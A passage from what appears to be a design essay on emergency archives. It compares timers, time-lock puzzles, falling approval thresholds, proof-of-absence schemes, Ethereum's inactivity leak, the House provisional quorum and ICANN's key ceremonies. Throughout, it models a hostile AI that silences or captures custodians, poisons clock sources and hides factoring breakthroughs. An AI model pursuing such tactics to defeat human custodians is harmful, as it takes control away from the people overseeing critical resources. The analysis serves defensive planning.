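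These assumptions suit an auction or an election better than a recovery. If people shut down networks to contain an AI, the members cannot publish. If the AI has compromised most computers, it may control most of the members. People holding paper shares in sealed envelopes would be slower but would not depend on computers.

| Clock | What has to survive | Effect of a check-in | What could end the delay early |
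|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated clock at the site | The clock, its power and the lock | Someone resets it by hand | Physical tampering |
| Time-lock puzzle | A clean computer and months of power | None on a copied puzzle | Faster chips, or factoring the modulus |
| Release network | Enough honest holders and a way to publish | Holders can wait, if they keep the shares themselves | Captured holders or false time |

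### Waiting at the door

A timer lets an attacker open the archive by silencing five custodians until the clock runs out, rather than having to capture them. The attacker also knows the date, so it can have people waiting when the archive opens. *Ensuring Your Second Life with Bitcoin* describes the same weakness in time locks on money, noting that a company that has custody of the frozen owner can wait for the lock to expire.

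A fixed time lock can also prevent an owner who notices a thief collecting keys from moving the money, so the two end up racing for it when the lock expires. A quorum of custodians can still change the archive's arrangements, but it cannot recall a puzzle that someone has copied. Four surviving custodians may know that an attacker is waiting but be unable to stop the opening unless the charter lets them cancel it.

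Suppose an attacker is trying to keep the custodians silent, and each week there is a 5% chance that enough check-ins get through to reset the clock. The attacker then has a 51% chance of keeping them silent for 13 weeks and a 26% chance for 26 weeks. If extra radios, couriers and meeting places raise the weekly chance of a reset to 20%, the attacker's chance over 13 weeks drops to about 5%. On these figures, better communications reduce the attacker's chance much more than doubling the timer does, without making survivors wait longer.

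The attacker could also tamper with the holders' clocks. Computers commonly get the time from servers, and Li and colleagues warn of "time source poisoning", in which an attacker changes the clocks by attacking those servers. None of the earlier networks they compare resists it. Their own design resists early release, but an attacker might instead want to delay release. An isolated clock avoids this problem. So does a puzzle, because its solvers do not need a shared clock, as Kavousi and colleagues note.

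### What the RSA results change

Anyone who factors a time-lock puzzle's modulus can use the maker's shortcut and get the key almost at once. RSA, a common system for encryption and digital signatures, also relies on the difficulty of factoring a product of two primes, so attacks on RSA can threaten these puzzles too.

On November 6, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, which are numbers of just over 300 digits. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains both. The first involves forged signatures. Many standards pad a message with fixed data before signing it, but DeepMind found that this padding stops helping once an attacker controls about half or more of the padded block. In a simulation, the agents' program needed less than a thousandth of the computing power required to factor the key.

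That attack works only if the attacker can submit chosen messages to a device that holds the private key. It does not shorten a time-lock puzzle, because the puzzle's maker has destroyed the primes and no such device exists. An attack that researchers in San Diego and Nancy published in September does not shorten the puzzle either. It needs billions of answers from such a device, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, and it forges signatures without recovering the private key, according to Schneier on Security (2026).

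DeepMind's second result does affect puzzles. An attacker who wants to factor many keys of the same length can do one large preliminary calculation for all of them. With the agents' new method, each additional 1024-bit key then takes about one-thirtieth of the computation that earlier bulk methods needed. Custodians who issued a new 1024-bit puzzle every month would produce 120 targets in ten years, and the attacker could use the same preliminary calculation for other people's keys as well.

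Even without that result, 1024 bits would be a poor choice. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that in September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor an 896-bit challenge number in about 10 days on thousands of chips.

Larger moduli are much harder to break. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind considers keys of 2048 bits or more safe. Tom's Hardware puts the work of breaking RSA by established methods at about 2^80 operations for 1024 bits, 2^112 for 2048 and 2^128 for 3072. Moving from 1024 to 2048 bits therefore multiplies the work by 2^32, or more than four billion, which is far more than a 30-fold saving could offset. Each squaring takes longer with a larger modulus, but the maker can require fewer of them, so the extra protection has little downside. A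 long modulus can still be weak if it is badly chosen. Schneier on Security describes a class of weak RSA keys, containing many zeros, that researchers found in real use.

Nobody can promise that factoring will stay hard for as long as an archive has to last. Rumours in late November that an AI laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA did not prove true. On November 25 Google published a paper in which its Cogentic system gives a proof that improves on the 1992 guarantee on factoring time, but Google had not yet released the files others need to check the proof by computer. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that existing methods already appeared to run about that fast, so even a correct proof would not give a practical attack. A hostile AI that found a practical attack would have strong reason to keep it secret.

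Quantum computers are a more predictable threat. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* traces estimates of the hardware needed to factor a 2048-bit key, which fell from a billion qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2012 to 20 million in 2019, and later to 1 million. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to cut the estimated number of basic operations further. No quantum computer that large exists yet. If one did, a larger modulus would help much less, because the work of quantum factoring grows roughly as the cube of the modulus's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by only about eight.

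Drafters have few substitutes. *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2015) described another way to build puzzles, but it came 22 years after the idea first appeared. A large quantum computer would also break the public-key encryption that many release networks use. Cryptographers have designed standards to replace that encryption, but Anthropic said on November 30 that an algorithm it had developed lowered its long-term confidence in two of these standards, while posing no practical threat to current systems.

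### Defences and their limits

One defence, proposed by Kavousi and colleagues, is to lock each share inside its own puzzle, so that even an attacker who captures all the holders has to wait before combining the shares. Survivors have to solve the puzzles too, so they still need a clean computer, and the delay also applies to an honest quorum. Kavousi and colleagues also describe a version that releases extra shares gradually.

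Drafters could also combine all three clocks, with a site clock, a puzzle and a release network each releasing one share of a key that takes any two shares to reconstruct. Suppose each clock has a 10% chance of failing in the disaster and a 5% chance of letting an attacker get its share early, all independently. The chance that survivors cannot get the key then falls to 2.8%, and the chance that an attacker gets it early falls to 0.7%. The gain shrinks if one event can disable several clocks, such as a regional power failure that stops both the site clock and the computer working on the puzzle.

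Extra clocks don't stop an attacker who keeps the custodians silent for the full period, because the time really has passed. Requiring a second sign of disaster, as Perimeter did with explosions, would make that attack harder, but the archive would sometimes stay shut when it should open.

If the attacker reaches an archive first, the damage depends on what is inside. The attacker gains almost nothing from published software but could destroy the copy, so copies should be kept at several sites whose timers end on different dates. The attacker would then have to send people to every site, and survivors who lost one copy could go to the next. Signing keys should not be behind a timer, because an attacker who reaches one site first can use them everywhere.

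## Approval thresholds that fall over time

When a timer runs out, the number of custodians who must approve drops from five to zero in one step. A falling threshold lowers that number gradually, so a few survivors can open the archive while anyone without a key share still cannot. The charter can lower the threshold on fixed dates or only when somebody shows that particular custodians are absent. Fixed dates require no judgement about who is alive, but they weaken the archive even when every custodian is still available. A rule that requires proof of absence keeps the full quorum until custodians go missing, but it is only as reliable as the channel through which a custodian reported absent could object.

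### Extra shares on fixed dates

Kavousi and colleagues call their version decrementing-threshold timed secret sharing. The dealer splits the key as usual, so that any five shares reconstruct it, but also makes four extra shares that no custodian holds. The dealer seals these inside time-lock puzzles, which a computer can solve only through a long calculation, and then has no further role. Each extra share recovered reduces the number of custodians needed by one.

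Suppose the archive needs five shares, and the puzzles release four extra shares, one every 60 days. Four surviving custodians can then open the archive on day 60, three on day 120, two on day 180 and one on day 240. Someone without any custodian's share can never open it, because the puzzles release only four shares. Kavousi and colleagues also lock the custodians' own shares for an initial period, which this example leaves out.

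An attacker who has captured two shares can also open the archive on day 180, since a stolen share works as well as one used by its custodian. The scheme guarantees that the attacker learns nothing about the key before then.

The puzzles form a chain, so the computer must solve each one before starting the next. The chain takes 240 days on one machine, whereas four separate puzzles of 60, 120, 180 and 240 days would take 600 days of computing. If the attacker's chip is 20 times faster than the dealer assumed, two stolen shares are enough on day nine. The gap between the two LCS35 solvers was similar.

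The countdown also continues when all nine custodians are alive and well. To stop it, they have to change the archive's key and issue new shares and puzzles. New shares of the same key would not help, because an attacker could still combine two old shares with the old puzzles. Even a new key does not protect contents the attacker has already copied.

Kavousi and colleagues designed the scheme partly for groups that lose members. In one of their examples, 52% of the holders must sign to spend a shared fund, and an attacker who controls 51% refuses. The honest holders can never reach 52%, but extra shares would eventually let them spend the fund. The scheme is also meant to make holders act sooner. If only some of them need to act, each may wait for the others, and a falling threshold makes waiting riskier. In an archive this pressure could do harm, because custodians still checking whether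 an emergency was real might open it early to avoid a weaker quorum later.

They argue that releasing enough extra shares for everyone does not breach security, because much of the research on secret sharing assumes that all holders eventually learn the secret. That assumption does not suit an archive, which should never open unless there is an emergency.

### How far the threshold should fall

Drafters can stop the threshold from falling below any chosen level by making fewer extra shares. With two extra shares, for example, the archive always needs at least three custodians. The table shows the effect of each step when a disaster leaves each custodian with a 30% chance of being reachable and an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each one. All of these chances are independent.

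| Day | Custodians needed | Chance that survivors can open | Chance that the attacker can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 60 | 4 | 27% | 0.8% |
| 120 | 3 | 54% | 5% |
| 180 | 2 | 80% | 23% |
| 240 | 1 | 96% | 61% |

The early steps help the survivors much more than the attacker. The last step, from two custodians to one, adds 16 percentage points to the survivors' chance and 39 to the attacker's.

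Whether a step is worthwhile depends again on H, the loss from a wrongful opening, and B, the loss from a wrongful closure. The step from three custodians to two raises the survivors' chance of opening the archive by 27 percentage points and the attacker's by 17, so it is worthwhile if 0.27 × B is more than 0.17 × H, that is, if H is less than about 1.5 times B. By the same calculation, H must be less than about 23 times B for the step to four custodians, 6 times B for the step to three, and 0.4 times B for the step to one. The threshold for signing keys, with H at nine times B, could therefore drop to four custodians but no further. The threshold for clean computers could drop to two if H and B are about equal, and the threshold for published software could drop to one. These limits on H are somewhat too high, because an attacker can also exploit a low threshold in years without a disaster,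 when it does not help the custodians.

The falling threshold is most useful against an attacker who wants the archive to stay shut. Permanently removing five of the nine custodians would keep it shut for good under strict closure, but with a falling threshold it delays the survivors by only 60 days, and each further removal adds another 60. To block the archive permanently, the attacker must remove all nine custodians, or seven if the threshold stops at three.

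### Showing that a custodian is gone

If the threshold falls only when custodians are absent, the others have a reason to lie about who is absent. *Paralysis Proofs*, a Hacking Distributed blog post by the designers of the scheme with that name, describes three business partners who own some bitcoin together. All three must sign to spend it, so that nobody can spend it without the other two, but if one partner dies, the others lose the money. Letting two partners sign when the third is missing would prevent that loss, but any two could then spend the money at any time by pretending that the third was missing.

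*Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019) gets round this by giving the partner reported missing a chance to reply in public. Suppose Bob and Carol report that Alice has vanished. A program running in a protected part of a processor prepares two linked transactions for the Bitcoin blockchain. The first creates a tiny payment that Alice can spend at once with her own key, which proves the key is still in use. The second changes the signatures required from three of three to two of three, so that Bob and Carol can spend the money together. It becomes valid only after another 144 blocks have joined the blockchain, which takes about 24 hours, and only if Alice has not spent the tiny payment. If she has, all three must still sign.

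Zhang and colleagues tried both outcomes on Bitcoin's test network. A user who answered a false accusation kept control, and a user who had disappeared lost it when the response period ended.

Changing the approval rule is not enough for an archive whose key exists only as shares, because four custodians would still lack the fifth share needed to rebuild the key. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that supplies a missing share. The three partners move their money to an arrangement that needs three of four shares, and the protected processor holds the fourth. The processor releases its share only when it receives proof that a partner is absent. An attacker who breaks into the processor gets one share and still needs two partners' shares. A device at the archive's site could hold extra shares in the same way, though an attacker who broke into it would get them all.

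### When a lower threshold removes a veto

Zhang and colleagues require that a change of rule take nothing away from anyone still alive. After the change, only a group that includes every living person may have access. To avoid paralysis, they also require that if the living cannot satisfy the current rule, they must be able to switch to one they can satisfy, as long as nobody living loses rights. If too few people are left for any of the rules the designers provided, the resource stays locked.

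An example with four people shows why the condition on rights matters. Suppose any three of them can open a safe, and one goes missing. The remaining three must now all agree to open it, so each has a veto. Lowering the threshold to two, a majority of those remaining, would let two of them overrule the third. The safe choice is to keep the old rule, which the three can still satisfy.

With nine custodians and a quorum of five, the same condition lets the threshold fall only when fewer than five are alive, and then only to the number who remain. If three or four survive, all of them must agree. This protects the archive against forcing better than requiring a majority of the living. Suppose an attacker has captured two custodians. Under a majority rule, the attacker can open the archive by silencing six of the seven loyal custodians, because two is a majority of the remaining three. If every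 living custodian must agree, the attacker has to silence all seven.

The drawback is that one captured custodian can block an opening. If an attacker removes four custodians and captures a fifth, who answers every challenge but always votes no, the remaining four cannot open the archive. Under strict closure, the attacker could have simply removed the fifth custodian, so the scheme only forces the attacker to capture that custodian instead, which is harder.

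In another design, Zhang and colleagues partly solve the problem of a person who responds but refuses to cooperate. A company and its customer must both approve each payment. If the company ignores a valid request, the customer can have the company removed, and the company can appeal only if its protected hardware finds that the customer gave the wrong password. A machine that can check a password still cannot check whether a custodian has a good reason to vote no, so an honest custodian who thinks the emergency is a trick would look the same as a captured one.

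### A channel that the attacker cannot censor

The proof of absence depends on one strong assumption. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker corrupt any number of participants and control the whole network except one channel. Everyone must be able to send and receive messages on that channel within a known time, and the messages must stay on record. They use a blockchain as this channel because many computers around the world keep copies and a user needs to reach only a few of them.

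If an attacker can keep Alice from reaching the blockchain for 24 hours, her silence counts as proof that she has gone. An isolated custodian cannot reach it either, so her silence would be just as ambiguous. The scheme is therefore useful only if drafters can build a channel that survives the disaster.

Suppose again that an attacker has captured two custodians and wants to silence the other seven during the response window. If each of the seven has a separate route, and the attacker has a 50% chance of blocking each route, the chance of silencing all seven is 0.8%. The chance of silencing at least six, which is enough under a majority rule, is 6%. If all seven depend on a single channel that the attacker has a 50% chance of blocking, the attacker's chance of success is 50% under either rule.

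An archive would probably have to replace the blockchain with radio announcements, couriers and notices at agreed places, and extend the 24-hour window to several weeks. A public challenge would also reveal to an attacker which custodians the others had lost touch with.

A thief with Alice's key could also forge replies as easily as check-ins, answering for her after her death and keeping the threshold from falling. Zhang and colleagues assume that anyone who becomes incapacitated never recovers. But a custodian who had only lost contact may return after the others have removed her, so an archive would need a rule in its charter on whether she regains her vote.

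### Ethereum's inactivity leak

Ethereum, a public blockchain, lowers its threshold automatically. Computers called validators vote on which blocks belong to the record, and their owners have deposited money, called a stake. A block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the total stake have voted for it. If validators with more than a third of the stake stop voting, the network can still add blocks but can't make them final.

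After four 6.4-minute epochs without a final block, the network starts an "inactivity leak", which gradually takes money from absent validators. Each validator has an inactivity score, I, which rises by 4 for each epoch it misses and falls by 1 for each epoch in which it votes. During a leak, a validator with stake s loses I × s / 2^26 per epoch. After t missed epochs its score is 4t, so the penalty keeps growing, and the validator has about e^(−t²/2^25) of its stake left. It loses roughly 0.15% in the first day, 7% in the first week and almost half in three weeks.

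Votes count in proportion to stake, so the voting validators' share grows as absent validators lose stake. Suppose validators with 60% of the stake are voting and the other 40% are absent. The voting validators will hold two thirds of the remaining stake once the absent validators' stake has shrunk to 30% of the original total, which takes 3,107 epochs, or about two weeks.

The leak first started on Ethereum's main network in May 2023. Thiery (2023), in *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*, traces the trouble to Prysm and Teku, two programs that validators run, which struggled to process valid but old votes. Blocks stopped becoming final on the evening of May 11 and again the next day. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*, participation fell to 30.7% in one epoch, and the second delay lasted nine epochs, or nearly an hour. EthStaker's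 *Finality issue May 2023* (2023) puts the second delay at eight epochs.

This barely tested the leak. A validator absent for the roughly five epochs after the leak started would have lost about a millionth of its stake, far too little to change the outcome of a vote. The Ethereum Foundation said in a statement, which appears in The Block's *Ethereum developers release patches for recent beacon chain finality issues*, that the network recovered once all the programs had caught up. It credited the variety of programs in use, since the fault had not affected all of them.

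Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* describes how, in February 2025, three widely used programs on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, had the wrong address in their settings and accepted an invalid block. Validators running those programs held more than two thirds of the stake, so most of the network voted for a bad record. On that record, the validators who had correctly rejected the block counted as absent. To repair the network, developers had to give operators ways to reject the block by hand and connect to computers known to be following the right record. A falling threshold similarly shifts power to whichever custodians are counted as present, and they may all have made the same mistake, for example because they rely on one source of news.

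### Two final records

Unlike a fixed threshold, the leak can let a divided network finalise two different records. If the network splits into two halves that cannot communicate, neither has two thirds of the stake, so at first neither can make a block final. But each half counts the other as absent and drains its stake, until each has more than two thirds of the stake remaining on its own record and can finalise blocks alone.

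*Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff et al., 2024) calculates how long this takes when the honest validators are split evenly. Hostile validators can speed it up by voting on both sides, so that each side counts them as present.

| Hostile share of the stake | Epochs until two conflicting final records | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,685 | Three weeks |
| 20% | 3,107 | Two weeks |
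| 33% | 502 | Two days |

The last two figures follow from the formula above. If 20% of the stake is hostile, each side starts with 60%, made up of that 20% and half of the honest 80%, so the absent 40% has to shrink to 30% of the original stake. If 33% is hostile, each side starts with 66.5%, just below two thirds, so a very small leak is enough.

With no attacker, each side reaches two thirds of the stake when the network expels the absent validators, which have by then lost almost half of theirs. Sigma Prime's *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)* explains that expelled validators have to queue to leave and keep losing stake while they wait. The queue makes little difference to the danger, because even if nobody left, the formula would give each side two thirds after about 4,820 epochs, less than a day later.

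The network can confiscate a validator's stake for voting on both sides, but only after somebody has seen both votes. Pavloff and colleagues found that hostile validators with 33% of the stake could avoid this offence and still produce two final records after 556 epochs, or about two and a half days. They also found that a hostile group that starts with as little as 24.21% of the stake can end up with more than a third, as honest validators lose theirs. They consider such attacks unlikely in practice. *Inactivity Leak unveiled*, a short summary of the same research, describes the underlying problem as choosing liveness at the expense of safety.

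### Custodians who lose touch with each other

Once the approval threshold for an archive with nine custodians falls below five, two separate groups could approve contradictory decisions. Any two groups of five share at least one member, who can refuse to support both decisions, but two groups of four may have no member in common. In general, two groups of k chosen from n custodians must overlap only if 2k is greater than n.

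Suppose a broken network separates the nine custodians into a group of five and a group of four. The five meet, conclude that the emergency is a hoax and vote to keep the archive shut. The four hear nothing from the five, wait for the response window to close, declare them absent and open the archive. Each group has followed the charter. Even if both groups want to open the archive, they could appoint different successors or announce different signing keys as genuine. Survivors who received software from both would not know which to trust.

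A conflict between custodians could be harder to repair than one between blockchains. People can agree to abandon one of two records, as Holesky's operators abandoned the invalid one, but they cannot make disclosed plans secret again. Ethereum can also fine validators who support both sides. Custodians have no deposit to lose, and after a disaster there may be nobody to collect a fine.

An archive has the advantage of being in a physical place. If a single device at the site holds the extra shares, both groups have to go there. The device can record each request, and a guard can tell the four what the five decided. Drafters who spread copies over several sites lose this protection unless they keep the extra shares at only one site, which an attacker could then destroy.

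Ethereum's penalty for offline validators is a useful model for an archive because it starts slowly, so a validator loses almost nothing in an hour offline but a great deal over weeks. A charter could likewise wait 90 days before first lowering the approval threshold and 30 days before each later reduction. The archive's waiting period should not be based on the two days to three weeks that separated validators take to reach conflicting decisions, because that time depends on Ethereum's penalty formula and the size of the hostile share.

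### The provisional quorum in the US House

The US House of Representatives has a rule of this kind for people rather than computers. The Constitution requires a majority of the House to be present for business. According to GPO's *House Practice*, that means 218 members when all 435 seats are filled and 217 when deaths or departures have reduced the membership to 432. Confirmed deaths therefore lower the threshold. But the Congressional Research Service's *Voting and Quorum Procedures in the House of Representatives* explains that missing, injured and stranded members still count towards the total, so a disaster could leave the House unable to act even if hundreds of members survived.

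In 2005 the House adopted a procedure for this case. It has four steps, which must follow one another without an adjournment:

1. The members present deal with a motion to compel the absent ones to attend.
2. The House calls its members for 72 hours, not counting recesses, and still has no quorum.
3. The Sergeant at Arms, the House's chief security officer, gives the Speaker and the party leaders a report on the missing members. It lists those who are incapacitated, those who are well but cannot attend, and those whom nobody can account for. The Speaker announces what it contains, and nobody can appeal.
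4. The House calls its members for another 24 hours and again has no quorum.

The number of members who answer the final call becomes the "provisional number" of the House, and a majority of that number is a quorum. Suppose 100 of the 435 members are known to have died, 200 are missing or injured, and 135 answer. The ordinary quorum would be 168 of the 335 who may be living. The provisional quorum is 68, and if only 68 attend, 35 of them can pass a bill.

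The rule deals with returning members better than Paralysis Proofs do. A member who arrives late raises the provisional number, and if enough arrive to make an ordinary quorum, the provisional one lapses. The Sergeant at Arms must update the report every day the House meets. While the House relies on a provisional quorum, the members present cannot permanently remove a colleague who is well but unable to get there.

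The House procedure also uses better evidence than silence alone, because the Sergeant at Arms has to consult the House's physician and clerk, as well as public health and law enforcement officials. An archive could give a similar task to someone who holds no key share and gains no power from the result. But the procedure assumes that these officials are alive and can communicate, and that surviving members can reach the House's meeting place. The two calls take 96 hours, much less than the 60-day wait for an extra share, but that gives a custodian on another continent little time to travel.

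### The objection to a House of survivors

The main legal objection is that the Constitution requires a majority of the House for a quorum, and a House rule cannot change the Constitution. A member raised this in 2005, but the Speaker declined to rule on it, as earlier Speakers had done with constitutional questions. The House voted 224 to 192 to consider the package that contained the rule, then adopted it 220 to 195. No court has settled the matter. *What's in a House quorum?* (Marquette, 2020) reported that the House had never used the rule and nobody had challenged it in court. The Congressional Research Service doubts whether a member could sue until the House had used the rule.

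Brian Baird, a former House member who began studying the problem on the night of September 11, 2001, calls the rule "totally unconstitutional" in Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026). Under the rule, he says, "whoever survives, that's the House". The Continuity of Government Commission, a nonpartisan group, also wants the House to repeal parts of it. The commission considers the rule "both unconstitutional and unwise" because it could reduce the quorum to a very small number, according to *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress* (Shalala, 2022). Others think Congress has already done enough. Roll Call's *Torn from the pages of a thriller or disaster planning?* (2022) reports that a speaker at a hearing that year argued that earlier Congresses had addressed the "quorum trap" and noted that in 2004 a constitutional amendment had fallen well short of the two-thirds it needed.

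The charter's drafters can avoid the legal objection by including the lower quorum from the start, but the survivors may still be unrepresentative, and a hostile AI makes that problem more serious. Baird points out that a gunman would need to kill only a few members to change which party controls Congress. An attacker could similarly choose which custodians to remove. Suppose two of the nine custodians are captured and an accident kills six at random. The chance that both captured custodians are among the three survivors is 8%. An attacker who can choose the six victims can guarantee that both survive. Under a rule that requires a majority of the living custodians, those two can then open the archive.

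The commission would rather replace missing members than lower the quorum. Each member would submit a list of possible replacements, and someone from the list would serve until a special election. The commission first favoured doing this only after many deaths, but dropped that condition because nobody might know how many members had died after an attack. It now recommends replacing every member who dies in this way, even in ordinary times. Congress has made little progress on this, although a member proposed an amendment again in July 2026. A separate law requires special elections within 49 days when more than 100 seats are vacant, but some state officials doubt they could hold them in time.

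Replacing dead custodians keeps the quorum at five, so two separated groups could not both act, provided that each replacement takes over a dead custodian's place instead of adding a new one. In an archive, the listed replacements would need key shares before the disaster, which would bring the same extra vetting and risk of capture as appointing deputies.

The commission also wants replacements for incapacitated members when the dead and incapacitated together exceed half of either chamber. A member wrongly declared incapacitated could return at once by declaring themselves able to serve. This protection makes sense in a legislature, where colleagues would recognise the member. In an archive with a falling threshold, an attacker could use a forged message to keep the contents locked. If four survivors have established that the other five are gone, and all four agree to open, a convincing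 claim that a fifth is alive would raise the threshold back to five. The charter could require returning custodians to appear in person before they count again, but a genuine custodian who was still cut off could not then stop the opening.

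## Passing authority to people on the spot

Even if the approval threshold has fallen to one, the archive stays shut when no custodian can reach it. Fallback local authority gives the decision to people who are already there, such as the guards, the site's engineers or officials from the nearest town. Unlike a timer, which opens the archive whatever is happening outside, these people can check conditions first and refuse to open it.

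A charter has to specify who receives this authority, what event transfers it, which compartments they may open and how they answer for it later. It might let any three of five senior staff open the software compartment once 60 days have passed without a quorum and they have seen for themselves that the nearest towns are in trouble. They would have to keep a signed record for the custodians to inspect.

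### Permission without the means

Even with the charter's permission, guards cannot decrypt an archive whose key exists only as shares. For the fallback to work, drafters must also leave a way to decrypt it at the site, such as a sealed copy of the key, which a thief could use without any custodian. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each person, the chance of capturing at least five of nine custodians is 0.09%, while the chance of capturing at least two of four guards is 5%.

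Nuclear planners faced the same problem when they gave commanders authority in advance. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that such a commander cannot depend on a code from the capital, because the arrangement is meant for when no one there responds. The commander must therefore hold everything a valid order needs, and could use it to make an unauthorised order look valid to the crews who receive it.

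A compromise is to give people at the site a way in that is slow and leaves obvious damage. ICANN does roughly this with the key at the top of the internet's naming system.

### ICANN's plan for missing officers

The root key signs other keys for a limited time, so ICANN holds a ceremony about every three months to make new signatures before the old ones expire. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers", who come from organisations independent of ICANN, to take part in using the key. (IANA is the part of ICANN that runs the key, and KSK stands for key signing key.) Each officer has a physical key to a safe deposit box containing a credential that helps activate the machine. But the boxes are at ICANN's own sites, and staff can drill them open, so they would still be able to use the root key without the officers, although they would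 not have their ordinary permission to do so.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (October 3, 2025) covers what happens when the officers cannot attend. Staff tell them that a ceremony is necessary and look for a later date. If the signatures would expire before then, staff drill the boxes open, film the event, and write attestations of what they do. They can avoid drilling if the officers have time to courier their physical keys in tamper-evident packaging. Once enough officers can attend in person, ICANN holds an extraordinary ceremony to make fresh signatures and hand out new keys to the boxes.

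The plan also has staff make a temporary new root key if every machine holding the current one has failed and the recovery key shareholders, who could help restore it from a backup, are missing. Staff then publish the new key so that the world's computers can trust it instead. They do the same if they cannot get into either site. When the shareholders return, they receive new credentials at another ceremony.

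An archive could copy the drill but not the temporary key, because a new key would not decrypt files encrypted with the old one. Nor could staff recreate software that had been checked before the compromise. A new root key, by contrast, is as good as the old one once everyone trusts it, though *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) calls changing it "uniquely complex" because computers all over the world need updating.

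ICANN can also decide when to transfer authority more easily than an archive can, because everyone knows when the signatures expire and the officers can usually say whether they can come. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), a policy committee decides whether an incident calls for the disaster procedure. An archive's staff would have no fixed deadline, and the people who might serve on such a committee could be missing too.

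### The ceremonies of 2020

ICANN had to have a safe drilled open even before it ran short of officers. On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony, an equipment safe would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late. Having to drill for 20 hours would seriously hinder someone trying to break into an archive secretly, but survivors would have plenty of time.

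Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN had designed its sites to allow ceremonies without them, but Davies admits that the exact conditions for holding one "had not been well defined". A week before the April ceremony, the board approved four options, set out in ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020).

| Option | Who takes part | When ICANN would give up on it | Who decides |
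|---|---|---|---|
| A | The normal quorum, on April 23 | If attendance looks too uncertain | President of PTI, the affiliate that operates the key |
| B | Only people based in the United States | If impossible by May 8 | President of ICANN |
| C | Only people based in Los Angeles | If impossible by June 19 | ICANN's board |
| D | Nobody, as signing stops | Last resort | |

More drastic steps required approval from more senior people. An archive's fallback does the opposite, giving the most serious decision to junior people because their seniors are missing.

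ICANN chose Option C, and four officers sent in their physical keys, one more than the minimum. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) describes how they wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags. Staff opened the bags only during the ceremony, so that each officer could check over a video stream that nobody had disturbed their key. Seven people were present, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. They made nine months of signatures instead of three so that ICANN would not need another ceremony that year.

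Some engineers disliked the plan. Myasoedov (2020) warned on a mailing list that using the officers' credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that trust should also rest on outside audits, published footage and logs.

The officers' presence is a strong safeguard against dishonest staff. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people from four roles to reach and activate the machine. PTI chose these combinations so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%. Dropping the requirement for officers while keeping every other requirement would make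 a successful conspiracy about 270 times as likely. In 2020 the increase was probably much smaller, because the officers had agreed to the plan and were watching.

The exception continued after the spring. *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* (Pavez, 2020) announced another ceremony with seven local staff for February 2021, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 43* (2021) records that attendance was still minimal that October. This is not evidence of abuse, because the pandemic had also continued, but a charter should state what ends the staff's authority as well as what starts it.

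ICANN's substitutes for the officers' presence also depended on a working internet and honest video, and an archive's staff could count on neither.

### Predelegation under Eisenhower

Presidents who gave commanders nuclear authority in advance expected communications to fail altogether. Feaver and Geers describe instructions based on an authorisation President Eisenhower gave on May 22, 1957. The instructions let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

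The main aim of passing authority down was to make killing the president less useful to an enemy. Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, says that attacking a country's leaders and their communications is probably the only imaginable way to win a nuclear war decisively. If an archive must stay shut whenever its custodians cannot convene, an AI that wants it to stay shut has a similar reason to remove them.

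Feaver and Geers explain why the alternatives to predelegation looked worse. The constitutional line of succession could be too slow, and few of the people on it would be ready to manage a nuclear war. If command instead passed automatically down the ranks, the country could end up with "multiple presidents" as officials lost and regained contact. Predelegation left legal authority with the president, who could take back control once communications were working. It also cost almost nothing compared with building networks to survive every possible attack.

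Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked the defence secretary to make sure every commander understood them the same way. Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation was much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air defence missiles. Crews had only a short time to use these effectively, and misuse might do less harm because the missiles would explode mainly over the United States and Canada. By the same reasoning, an archive's staff should get authority over the compartments where delay does the most harm and a mistake does the least.

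Careful wording did not ensure that commanders would interpret their instructions cautiously. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the US bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The instructions could also authorize far too broad a response. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changes so that commanders could respond to one country without attacking the other, and could answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. An archive's charter would be similarly broad if it let staff open every compartment after a single event.

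### Britain's letters of last resort

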